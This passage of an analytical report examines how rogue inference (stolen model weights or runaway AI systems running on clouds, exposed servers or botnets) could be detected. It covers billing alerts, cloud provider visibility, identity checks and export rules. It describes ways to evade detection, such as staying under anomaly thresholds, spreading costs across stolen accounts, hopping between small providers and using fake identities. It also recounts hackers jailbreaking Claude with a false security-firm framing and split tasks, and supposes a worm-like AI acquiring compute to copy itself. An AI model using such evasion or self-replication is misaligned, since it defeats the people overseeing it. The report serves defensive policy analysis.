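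AWS credits its security service GuardDuty with finding the campaign and doesn't mention bills. GuardDuty flagged logins from unusual networks and locations, commands unusual for the account, and connections to known mining services. AWS is describing its own product, and it doesn't say how long detection took or how many false alarms there were.

Some of these signs would also appear if an intruder used a stolen account to run a language model. The logins could come from an unusual place, and an account that had never used GPUs might suddenly start dozens. Connections to a mining service are more distinctive, because few businesses have a reason to make them. Inference has no equivalent sign, because a model can run without contacting any particular outside service.

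### One server on two bills

How much a theft stands out on a cloud bill depends on the other charges. Suppose an intruder uses somebody's account to rent one server with eight data-centre GPUs at $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day. This is an assumed round figure, since real prices vary with the GPU, the provider and the contract.

By default, AWS sends an anomaly alert only if the extra spending is at least $100 and more than 40% of the expected amount. The table applies this rule to a small account, a large account, and one team within the large account.

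| What the monitor covers | Normal spending per day | Increase from the server | Above the default threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An account that spends $500 a month | $17 | 7,200% | Yes |
| An account that spends $5 million a month | $167,000 | 0.7% | No |
| One team in the large account, spending $60,000 a month | $2,000 | 60% | Yes |

The server costs more in a day than the small account's owner normally spends in two months. An intruder on the large account could run 55 such servers at once and stay below the 40% threshold.

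The default monitor compares each AWS service with its own past spending, so the large company would do slightly better than the table suggests. If server rental made up a fifth of its bill, one extra server would increase that part by 3.6%, still far below the 40% threshold. The company could lower the threshold, but ordinary changes in demand would then cause more false alarms. If its total spending normally varied by 5% from day to day, that variation would equal the cost of about seven servers.

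Monitoring smaller parts of the bill works better. AWS lets customers monitor accounts, teams and projects separately. At the default setting, the cost of one stolen server exceeds the threshold for any account, team or project that normally spends less than $3,000 a day.

The small account may not get an alert either. When an account starts using a new service, Cost Anomaly Detection needs ten days of data before it can detect anomalies. If the owner had only ever paid for storage, the server could run up $12,000 before the monitor was ready. A fixed daily budget of $50 needs no history, so it would avoid this problem.

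### Customers who pay for their own inference

A bill can only expose a theft if the person who receives it didn't agree to the spending. If somebody steals a model's weights and rents servers with their own money to run them, they expect the bill, and the company that owns the weights never receives it. An AI system with its own money and cloud account would cause no billing anomaly either.

If the customer used a stolen payment card, the cardholder might dispute the charge, but this could take weeks. To find a paying customer who is running stolen weights, the provider would have to inspect the workload or check the customer's identity.

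Sysdig found that people who use role-play software get their credentials from a mix of paid accounts, free trials and theft. Unusual spending may therefore reveal some of the accounts behind a reverse proxy, but others belong to owners who are happy to pay.

### Servers with no bill for each use

A company that runs a model on its own hardware has already paid for the GPUs, so extra prompts don't add a charge. Clark writes that an intruder using an exposed server of this kind faces "no quota and no invoice".

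Running inference on a GPU that is already switched on adds about 300 watts, which would cost about $1 a day at an assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity bill may arrive only once a month, so it would give the owner little more warning than the owner of an infected router gets.

Whether billing helps reveal an intruder therefore depends more on who owns the hardware than on whether the intruder runs a language model. The mining campaign on AWS ran no models, but the victims still faced charges for the servers. An intruder who runs a model on a server its owner left open to the internet may add nothing noticeable to any bill.

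### Thefts spread over many accounts

A thief who uses many accounts can keep the charge on each one smaller. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes a reverse proxy that sold access for $30 a month, listed 36 keys and had processed about 2.2 billion tokens in four and a half days. Sysdig estimated the cost to the keys' owners at almost $50,000.

That estimate assumes half the tokens were output, which costs more than input. The proxy's own counter treated every token as input and showed about $22,000. The real cost is probably between the two, because long role-play sessions resend a lot of earlier text as input.

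The $50,000 cost was spread very unevenly across the keys. About 80% of it came from Claude models on AWS, and the proxy listed only one AWS key, though it may have used others earlier. If a single account paid for all of that, its owner had a good chance of noticing, provided the owner had set a budget. An even split would have been about $300 per key per day, which would set off AWS's default alert on an account that spends $500 a month, but not on one that spends $5 million.

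Spreading the cost also requires more stolen accounts, each with its own logs and an owner who might notice. It works best for prompts to hosted models, because each request can go to a different account. The cost of running stolen weights is harder to spread, because the GPUs that hold a model normally have to be close together. At the assumed price, a model that fills an eight-GPU server would add $1,200 a day to one account, and a model that fits on a single GPU would add about $150. Both amounts are above AWS's $100 minimum, so either could still trigger an alert on a small account.

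The cloud provider may notice a pattern that no single victim can see. AWS discovered the mining campaign when its engineers found similar techniques in several customers' accounts. BotMiner found bots in a similar way, by comparing machines with one another.

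## What cloud providers can see and what identity checks add

When a customer rents GPUs with their own money to run stolen weights, nobody else receives an unexpected bill that would reveal the activity, and the cloud provider is usually the only other party that could notice. It runs the machines, holds the customer's details and can close the account.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that this position makes cloud providers useful to AI regulators. A provider can secure models against theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify what customers say about themselves and their work, and enforce rules by cutting off access. Banks and airlines already do similar work for governments when they check identities, keep records and turn some customers away.

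Heim and colleagues focus mainly on companies that train and deploy the most capable models. They mention something close to rogue inference only once they turn to enforcement, suggesting that a provider could disable an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. They say providers can easily close an account but can't yet block a particular model, because finding it would require looking at customers' code or data.

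### What a provider knows by default

The table summarises what Heim and colleagues learned from providers' privacy policies and from interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify or disguise it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, address, payment card, IP address, login times | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of GPUs, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
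| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes | Yes, but probably at a cost in performance |
| How busy each GPU and its memory are | Some providers collect it | Yes, but probably at a cost in performance |
| Code and data, including weights and prompts | No | The provider can't normally inspect it |

Billing records are the hardest to falsify, but they show only what a customer could be doing. Somebody who rents eight H200 GPUs for a month could be running a trillion-parameter model, training a small one or simulating the weather. Providers also measure incoming and outgoing data, so they could notice a 1 TB upload, but customers who run AI models upload large files routinely.

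A provider may be able to infer from GPU telemetry that a customer is running inference, but not whose weights the customer is using. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably recognise large-scale training and inference, but warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

The type of rental also affects what a provider can see. Providers can usually take readings from outside the customer's software, but on a "bare metal" server the customer controls all the software, while the provider still controls the network.

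### What inspection would take

To recognise stolen weights, a provider would have to examine the customer's files or the GPU's memory and compare them with a fingerprint supplied by the model's developer. A simple fingerprint of the file would stop matching if the thief quantised the weights or trained them a little further. The provider would need a comparison that tolerates such changes, and the developer would have to trust many cloud companies with the tools to run it.

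According to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies also promise not to access customer data without permission, unless they need to do so to keep the service running or comply with the law.

Confidential computing enforces that promise in hardware. The customer's code and data run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that even the machine's owner can't read. Nvidia's H100 has one, as do many data-centre processors from AMD and Intel. This environment can hide the weights, prompts and answers from the provider. The provider still knows the account, the number of GPUs, the hours of use, and roughly how much power the machine draws and how much data it sends.

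The same technology could help with verification. Heim and colleagues describe how a customer could prove one fact about a workload, such as which safety test they ran on a model, while keeping everything else secret. When they wrote, nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use. A customer running stolen weights wouldn't volunteer such a proof, so providers would have to require one from every customer. They would then need a policy for the very many public models that people have legitimately modified.

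### Companies that serve a model

A company that serves a model to customers can see much more than one that only rents out GPUs, because it normally receives the prompts in readable form and produces the answers itself. Heim and colleagues exclude model serving from their definition of a compute provider. Some companies, including Amazon and Google, both serve models and rent out GPUs.

Anthropic's detection of a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 shows how useful access to prompts can be. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation, banned the accounts and alerted organisations the group had attacked. In November 2025, Anthropic publicly attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few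 cases.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made the main decisions, so Claude was not acting on its own. The group's use of Claude was still rogue inference in the sense used here if breaking the provider's terms counts as unauthorised use, though the group had not stolen the model.

The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was working for a legitimate security company and splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic could still examine many requests together and work out their combined purpose. A company renting out GPUs would have known only that a customer's machines were busy.

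The case has limits as evidence. Anthropic hasn't explained exactly what first raised suspicion or how many innocent customers the same signs would have flagged. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several a second, which is faster than any human hacker could work but no faster than many legitimate agents. Some break-ins also succeeded before the bans took effect.

Above all, the hackers were using a model that ran on servers Anthropic could monitor. If they had run a public model on rented GPUs, nobody would have been reading their prompts. Bollinger and colleagues' "inference chokepoint" is therefore strongest for models that people can use only through the developer or its partners, and it weakens once the weights are public or stolen.

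### The proposal to check identities

A provider that can't read a customer's prompts can still check who the customer is. Banks have had to do this for decades under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government extend these rules to companies that rent out large amounts of computing power.

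Under this scheme, a provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it, then check these details against government registries. It would ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it, then watch for use that didn't fit the answer. It would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile, for instance because the source of their money was unclear. The government could order the provider to stop serving a customer.

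In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a rogue AI model that behaves like a worm and tries to acquire computing power, perhaps to copy itself. They argue that providers should verify that each customer is a legitimate legal entity. An AI system can't incorporate itself or hold a passport, so a strict check would force it to find a human accomplice, invent a false identity or use somebody else's account.

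However, the scheme as designed would rarely apply to such a system. Egan and Heim limit it to customers who use about as much computation as it took to train GPT-4, which they cite as costing an estimated $50 million. They leave inference for later work. They also expect most customers to use far less than the threshold and a few to use far more. A rogue model on one server would be far below the threshold, so the scheme would not check it.

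They suggest extending the scheme so that providers make light identity checks on all customers and reserve the full investigation for the largest. The light checks matter more for rogue inference.

### The law in December 2026

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who trained very large models. Heim and colleagues note that critics considered the identity checks ineffective against hackers and harmful to privacy and to US companies' competitiveness.

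The proposal rested on two presidential orders. Donald Trump's order of January 2021 covered identity checks to prevent cyberattacks, and Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added the reports on training. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his own still allows the Commerce Department to finish the part on identity checks. The department appears not to have done so, and US cloud companies seem to have no general duty to verify who rents their GPUs.

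A narrower rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For years, Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the most advanced US chips had apparently been able to rent them in other countries. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions.

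National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out how the rule works. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain customers access to a large amount of computing power. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule covers access through an intermediary and can also apply to chips that are already installed. Chip suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that already give such customers this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

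It is unclear whether BIS has the power to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the bureau used to advise that export rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to change the law, apparently because it thought it needed more authority. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now maintains that its ban has covered such rentals since 2023.

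The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would settle the question by adding remote access to the 2018 law on export controls. BIS could then require licences for remote access and punish violations (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). The House debated the bill on 12 January 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and passed it by 369 votes to 22. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

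The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted exports of some models' weights. The government never enforced this restriction, and the November rule formally removed it, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Stealing weights is still illegal under other laws, but cloud companies have one less reason to ask what their customers are running.

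Other governments don't appear to require cloud companies to look for rogue inference either. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates those who develop, sell or use AI systems, and EU and UK cybersecurity rules require cloud companies to protect their own services and report serious incidents. The EU also makes larger data centres report their energy use and data traffic, but those totals don't show what individual customers are doing. China's Cybersecurity Law requires real-name registration for services such as internet access and domain names, and its large cloud companies ask customers to verify their identity. These requirements are closer to a general KYC check, though they identify the customer rather than the model.

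### Thresholds that miss a single server

Most of these rules and proposals have thresholds chosen for large training runs. The table compares those thresholds with one server of eight GPUs, enough to run a trillion-parameter model if the GPUs are H200s. The rent is the $1,200 a day assumed earlier. The times are based on Heim and colleagues' estimate that 10^26 operations would take about 90 days on around 60,000 H100 GPUs.

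| Rule or proposal | What counts towards the threshold | Status | One eight-GPU server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egan and Heim's KYC scheme | About as much computation as GPT-4's training, or $50 million | Proposal | Over 110 years of rent |
| Training reports under Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations in a training run | Revoked | About 1,800 years of work |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 operations in training | In force, for model developers | About 180 years of work |
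| BIS rule of November 2026 | Capacity of 12 million TPP | In force | About 1% of the threshold |

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's computing capacity, not its past use. Twelve million TPP corresponds to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

The other rules count the operations used in training, so no amount of inference would reach their threshold, but the BIS rule counts computing capacity, regardless of how most customers use it. It does so even though it aims to stop companies from training advanced models (Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)). A very large inference service for a Chinese company could therefore need a licence. But 750 H200s could hold more than 90 copies of a trillion-parameter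 model. Smaller operations stay below the limit, and the rule wouldn't apply to a rogue customer with no link to the listed countries.

Lowering every threshold to eight GPUs would bring back the base-rate problem, because many ordinary businesses rent that many. Egan and Heim warn that a scheme covering all AI models would collect too much information to be useful.

### Is the cloud provider a chokepoint?

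A cloud provider can stop rogue inference only if it can see the workload, knows the customer, has a duty or an incentive to look, has the legal right to act, and has enough time to act before the workload moves. These conditions are worth testing separately because a provider that lacks any one of them may fail.

### Resellers and the view of the workload

A reseller rents machines from one company and rents them out to others, so the provider's customer may not be the person using the GPUs. The hardware owner has the power readings but knows only the reseller's name, while the reseller knows who the user is but may not have the readings. Each company may know less if there are more of them between the owner and the user.

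However, an intermediary only divides the traces between companies, and contracts or laws could require those companies to share them. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate anyone a customer sublets to. The 2024 proposal covered foreign resellers, and the BIS rule covers indirect access. Regulators therefore know how to address resellers, even if enforcement is slow.

Even with no reseller involved, a cloud provider sees much less of a workload than Anthropic saw of GTG-1002's requests, because the provider's readings don't show whose model is running.

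### False names and stolen accounts

Customers can make up much of the information they give cloud providers. Heim and colleagues mention websites that claim to use AI to generate convincing photographs of fake identity documents, and they expect fake business documents to follow. Banks have far more experience checking customers' identities, but they still struggle with shell companies that hide their real owners. An AI system that can write fluent emails and fill in forms might pass a simple identity check without human help.

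An identity check can be useful even if some customers evade it, because it narrows the search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a provider's million GPUs are running rogue inference, and that half of those are rented by new customers with doubtful identity documents. If such customers rent 10,000 GPUs in total, 0.5% of their GPUs are rogue, compared with 0.01% across the provider. Staff who check those GPUs first will find a rogue one 50 times as often as staff who check at random.

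An identity (KYC) check does nothing against an intruder in somebody else's account, because the account belongs to a real company that any such check would already have approved. The people behind the cryptomining campaign on AWS got in this way. A bill can expose such an intruder, while an identity check can obstruct someone who misuses an account they pay for themselves.

### Customers who pay

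A provider has little commercial reason to question a paying customer. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* gives an example from export controls, based on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech reportedly gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, in a deal worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips for INF Tech only after securing it as a customer, so it knew who would use them. This was a commercial deal, not rogue inference, but it shows that a company can know who its customer is and still want the business.

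Providers do look for fraud, because fraudulent customers often don't pay. They also want to avoid a reputation for hosting criminals. A rogue operator who pays on time and attacks nobody from the rented machines gives them neither reason to act.

Banking history suggests that penalties can change this. Egan and Heim describe how US regulators failed to enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers responded by splitting their deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. The system cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

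Suppliers can also put pressure on cloud providers. Nvidia has said it won't sell chips to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A cloud company that depends on Nvidia therefore has a strong reason to know at least where its customers come from. No supplier or regulator has yet put similar pressure on providers to look for stolen weights or runaway AI systems. Of the five conditions, this one seems the furthest from being met and the one a new law could change most quickly.

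An AI company that runs its own data centre is both developer and provider, so its incentives are different again. Heim and colleagues worry that such a company might conceal breaches of the rules. It would presumably want to find a rogue copy of its own model but might not want to tell anyone about it.

### Privacy and the right to act

Cloud customers such as hospitals, law firms and the provider's own competitors would object if the provider searched their machines for stolen models, and data protection law in many countries would restrict the search. Heim and colleagues also warn that governments could misuse any access that providers gain. European courts have twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States.

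They reply that a provider can do a lot without reading anyone's data. It already has billing records and technical readings, and it can ask the customer to explain anything odd, as a bank does with an unusual transfer. Privacy law also protects people more strictly than companies, which are the main customers for large amounts of computing power. The privacy law argument is weaker for inference than for training, because an individual can afford to rent a single GPU.

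Closing an account is legally easier than looking inside it. Providers' terms of service let them suspend customers who break the rules, and Heim and colleagues say providers already use this power widely. They also suggest milder steps, such as limiting a customer's access until an investigation ends. But a provider needs some evidence before doing either. If nearly all of its alarms are false, as in the earlier example of a million GPUs, a provider that suspended every flagged customer would soon lose most of its customers.

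### Small providers abroad

A provider can cut off an account at once, but deciding to do so takes longer. Anthropic took ten days to investigate GTG-1002, even with access to the prompts. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, in 2024, and that the investigation had become a criminal case, still open in November 2026. That case involved large quantities of hardware and several governments, so a cloud company investigating one suspicious account should be much faster. It might still be too slow, since the models in Air and colleagues' experiment could set up a new copy within an hour.

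A rogue operator can also choose its next provider. Heim and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem for training, because few companies can supply enough GPUs to train a leading model, and a developer might need more than ten providers to stay below a well-chosen threshold with each. Inference needs only one suitable server from one provider, and the operator can deliberately choose a small company in a country with no KYC rules.

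Each move does create a new chance of detection, because the operator has to open another account, pay, and transfer the weights. If each new provider had a 10% chance of catching the operator, the operator would have about a 35% chance of making ten moves unnoticed. But if caught once, the operator loses only one account, unless the provider warns the others.

Egan and Heim therefore want providers to share information about suspicious customers. They note that US competition law may restrict this, although authorities have said that properly designed sharing about cyber threats is unlikely to cause problems. Cryptographic methods could let two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

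The other reply is that small providers still have to buy their chips from somewhere. Heim and colleagues discuss restricting exports of advanced chips to countries that refuse to supervise their data centres. The BIS rule already uses this leverage by making suppliers ask foreign data centres about their customers. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. But this leverage is weakest over small numbers of GPUs, older chips and hardware bought years ago, which is where it is most needed against rogue inference.

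### Compared with the leverage against botnets

The hosting firms and domain registrars that helped fight botnets knew no more about their customers than a GPU provider does, and often less. They were effective because investigators could bring them evidence. Anyone who captured a copy of the malware could work out which server or domain it contacted, and a company could act on that address without reading its customers' files.

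Rogue inference on a rented GPU offers no such address. Outsiders can't capture a sample and extract an indicator that every other provider could search for. The closest equivalent would be a fingerprint of the stolen weights, but providers can't currently check for one without inspecting private data. Finding one rogue server may not help a provider find others.

Unlike police fighting a botnet, a cloud provider controls the computation itself. Switching off a GPU server stops the copy of the model running there, whereas malware stays on victims' machines after police take over a botnet's server, and may reconnect later. The provider can also require identification and payment before the model starts, which nobody could do with the owner of an infected router. Investigators can later use the provider's records to find the person behind the account.

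This advantage applies only to rented machines. To avoid identity checks, a rogue operator can look for poorly protected GPUs that somebody owns outright.

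## Inference on machines no provider watches

A rogue operator who avoids cloud providers has to use a machine that someone owns rather than rents, with or without the owner's consent. The larger the model, the fewer such machines can run it, because the GPU's memory normally has to hold all of the weights.

### How much hardware lies outside the large clouds

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. World capacity had passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The 29% that those five companies did not own therefore comes to the equivalent of about 4.4 million H100s.

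Cloud companies still own much of that 29%. Epoch AI thinks the most important owners after the five giants are probably smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which have their own customers and billing records. Chinese companies, AI developers, national laboratories and businesses that buy their own GPUs hold the rest, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown. If businesses and laboratories hold between a tenth and a third of the 29%, which is a guess, they have roughly 0.4 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

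Home computers are far more numerous. Peddie, in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, forecasts 193 million graphics boards in use by 2030. An earlier edition, *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter*, forecast 172 million over a slightly shorter period. Together the forecasts give a rough range, though neither is a count of boards in use today.

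In July 2026, 36% of users surveyed by the games store Steam had at least 16 GB of graphics memory and 47% had 8 GB or less, TechRadar (2026) reports. Less than a year earlier, only 6.8% had a 16 GB card. Some of that rise is probably a correction, because Steam's owner, Valve, has admitted that the survey misreported the memory of some cards, according to PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings*. HotHardware also suspects a quirk in how Steam picks the machines it surveys. Applying the older share to the lower forecast gives about 12 million cards with 16 GB, and applying the newer share to the higher forecast gives about 70 million with at least 16 GB.

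The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory. It was in about 0.42% of Steam users' machines in March 2026, according to The FPS Review's *Trends from the March 2026 Steam Hardware Survey*. That share implies 700,000 to 800,000 cards. All of these figures may be too high, since Steam users probably own better cards than other computer owners.

The last column of the table assumes 4-bit weights that fill three-quarters of the GPU memory, with the rest left for intermediate results.

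| Hardware | Estimated number outside the clouds | GPU memory | Largest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphics card with 8 GB or less | 81 to 91 million | Up to 8 GB | 12 billion parameters |
| Graphics card with 16 GB or more | 12 to 70 million | Mostly 16 GB | 24 billion parameters |
| RTX 5090 | 0.7 to 0.8 million | 32 GB | 48 billion parameters |
| One H100 in a company server | Up to 1.5 million | 80 GB | 120 billion parameters |
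| Company server with eight H200s | Up to 180,000 | 1,128 GB | 1.7 trillion parameters |

The last two rows draw on the same 0.4 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so they can't both be at their maximum. The open-weight models available in 2026 range from about a billion parameters to a trillion or more. Tens of millions of home computers could run the small ones, but a trillion-parameter model needs the kind of server few people have at home.

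### Model servers open to strangers

Some privately owned machines already run models for anyone who finds them. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, looked for them with Censys, a company that scans the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 hosts in 130 countries running Ollama, a free program for using models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but an owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. Just over 30% of the hosts were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

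Far fewer hosts were available at any one time. The scans lasted 293 days, and 36% of the hosts appeared only once. The scans may also have counted some machines more than once, because home internet addresses can change. About 23,000 hosts were persistently online and accounted for most of what the scans recorded.

The number of hosts that could run a useful model depends on the use. About 26% of the hosts, or 45,000, had models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the most common size. About 48%, or 84,000, advertised "tool calling", which lets a model run code or operate other software. SentinelLABS also identified about 5,000 hosts with both high capability and high availability. These were online 87% of the time on average, so about 4,350 would be reachable at a given moment.

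These hosts are exposed, but the scans don't show that anybody misused them. The scans also cover only machines that accept connections from the internet. They would miss a rogue model running on a machine that doesn't, along with the many private machines whose owners kept Ollama's default setting.

An exposed host can be found even if nobody can switch it off. Large cloud providers could disable the 32% of exposed machines they hosted. Another 32% were on telecom and residential networks, and SentinelLABS couldn't classify between 16% and 19%, depending on the method. SentinelLABS concludes that nobody could turn off all the machines centrally. But internet providers have contracts with households, and they passed on warnings to Sality's victims.

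### Ray clusters taken over for mining

Criminals have already built a botnet out of AI hardware. Ray is a free program that spreads AI work over a cluster of machines. Its developers intended it for closed networks, so anybody who can reach its control page can submit a job. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of the security company Oligo describe a group that used this open access to take over clusters around the world, with malware that spread from one exposed cluster to the next. They put the number of exposed Ray servers at more than 230,000, up from a few thousand in early 2024. Some of these are honeypots, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised.

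The group used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency, and Oligo doesn't report that the group ran language models on them. People directed the campaign, although they seem to have written some of their code with AI. The case still shows that intruders can get hardware suitable for running language models. The group looked for clusters with Nvidia A100 GPUs, which rent for $3 to $4 an hour each.

The campaign also shows how long a heavy load can go unnoticed. It may have begun in September 2024, over a year before Oligo identified it in November 2025. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while 23.9 GB of GPU memory was occupied, so an owner who checked only GPU use would have thought the GPU was idle. Some owners had another clue, because rival gangs fought over the same machines and often shut down legitimate jobs to free up capacity.

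Rogue inference could be even harder to notice on these clusters than mining was, because loading a model is normal on a cluster built to run AI.

Takedowns had little lasting effect. The group distributed its malware through GitLab, a code-sharing site, which removed its account on 5 November 2025. By 10 November the group was using GitHub, a similar site. It lost its code repository there on 17 November and created a new one the same day.

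### An advertised AI botnet

In July 2026, the security company Flare reported an advertisement for a botnet designed to sell AI computation. Morag (2026), in *Mycelium Framework*, calls it the first such offer Flare had seen. The seller claims the program sorts infected machines by their resources, such as a GPU, a local model or a stolen key for a commercial model, and gives each one suitable work. For instance, a machine with a stolen key might write targeted messages, while one with a small local model might produce bulk spam.

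There is no evidence that Mycelium works as described. The seller supplied no code and no proof that it runs, and Flare found no other trace of it. Morag thinks parts of the advertisement are exaggerated. He considers the design achievable because earlier malware has used nearly all of the techniques, but that doesn't show this seller has combined them. Flare sells monitoring of underground forums, which gives it a reason to treat such advertisements as important.

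If somebody did build it, defenders could look for two kinds of trace. The bots would receive orders over a C2 channel, as ordinary bots do, and those with local models would also load their processors. Morag recommends recording normal GPU and memory use on machines that have no reason to run inference, and watching for long encrypted connections from servers that don't usually make them. He warns that each sign can look legitimate alone, which is why BotHunter required a combination.

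### Splitting one model over home connections

Mycelium's advertisement describes giving separate jobs to separate machines. Combining their memory to run one large model is much harder.

A language model consists of layers that process each token in order. In the usual way of splitting a model over the internet, every machine holds a consecutive group of layers. The first machine computes its layers and sends the intermediate result to the second, and so on to the last, which produces the token. The next token of that conversation can't start until this is finished. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, add up the time for one step as:

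*T* = Σ (*c* + λ + *Bd*/*w*)

The sum runs over the machines. For each machine, *c* is its computing time, λ is the delay before data reaches the next machine, *B* is the number of conversations it handles together, *d* is the data per conversation, and *w* is the speed of the connection.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect with a 30-billion-parameter Llama model handling 32 conversations at once on three RTX 5090s. In a data centre with 45 Gbit/s connections, communication took up 17.8% of the inference time. When the machines were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, on links of 331 and 76.5 Mbit/s, it took up 56.6%. Each transfer between machines was only 416 KB, but took 58 milliseconds instead of 10.

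Many home connections are slower still. Chen and colleagues give a range of 20 to 500 Mbit/s. When they limited the links to 20 Mbit/s, their software, which compresses the data and overlaps sending with computing, produced 67 tokens a second in total, or about two a second for each of the 32 conversations. An older system, Petals, produced just over half as much. Guessing several tokens ahead, which can speed up a model on one machine, didn't help on the slow links because the machines had to send each other every guess.

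In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on seven gaming cards in separate data centres. Their system completed 0.40 requests a second in its best comparison, against 0.11 for an earlier system. Some of the researchers work for Gradient, which develops Parallax. The machines in the test had better connections than most homes, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds.

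Neither experiment used a model that needed so many machines. At 4 bits, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 GB and fits on a single RTX 5090, while a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB. The larger model would need about 42 home computers with 16 GB cards, each using 12 GB for weights. At 10 milliseconds per transfer, the delays would add up to 0.42 seconds per token. A 1,000-token answer would take seven minutes, plus the time for computing and sending the data.

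The machines also have to be online at the same time. The 5,000 best hosts in the Ollama study averaged 87% uptime. If 42 such machines failed independently, all 42 would be online only about 0.3% of the time. An operator could keep spare machines with copies of each group of layers, as Parallax does to handle machines leaving, but this would take many more machines.

Splitting a model across machines is more practical for work that can wait, such as processing many documents, because many conversations can pass through the machines at once. It would be a poor way to run an agent that has to react quickly.

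Splitting a model across machines also creates much more network traffic than running it on one. In the 20 Mbit/s test, each machine would have had to send roughly 57 GB a day to the next if it ran continuously, about 2,500 times as much data as the text itself. The machines would exchange this data in a regular pattern, the kind of behaviour BotMiner was built to find.

### What the owner, the electricity company and the internet provider could notice

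The average US home uses about 29 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, which is a load of 1.2 kilowatts. The table compares that load with those of a bot and two inference machines. The figure for the eight-GPU server is based on Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. The same server in a house would draw somewhat less, because it wouldn't share a large cooling system.

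| Load | Added power | Share of an average US home's use | Share of a 10-megawatt data centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bot on a small device, during an attack | 2 watts | 0.2% | 0.00002% |
| One GPU going from idle to inference | 300 watts | 25% | 0.003% |
| Server with eight GPUs | 11 kilowatts | About 900% | 0.1% |

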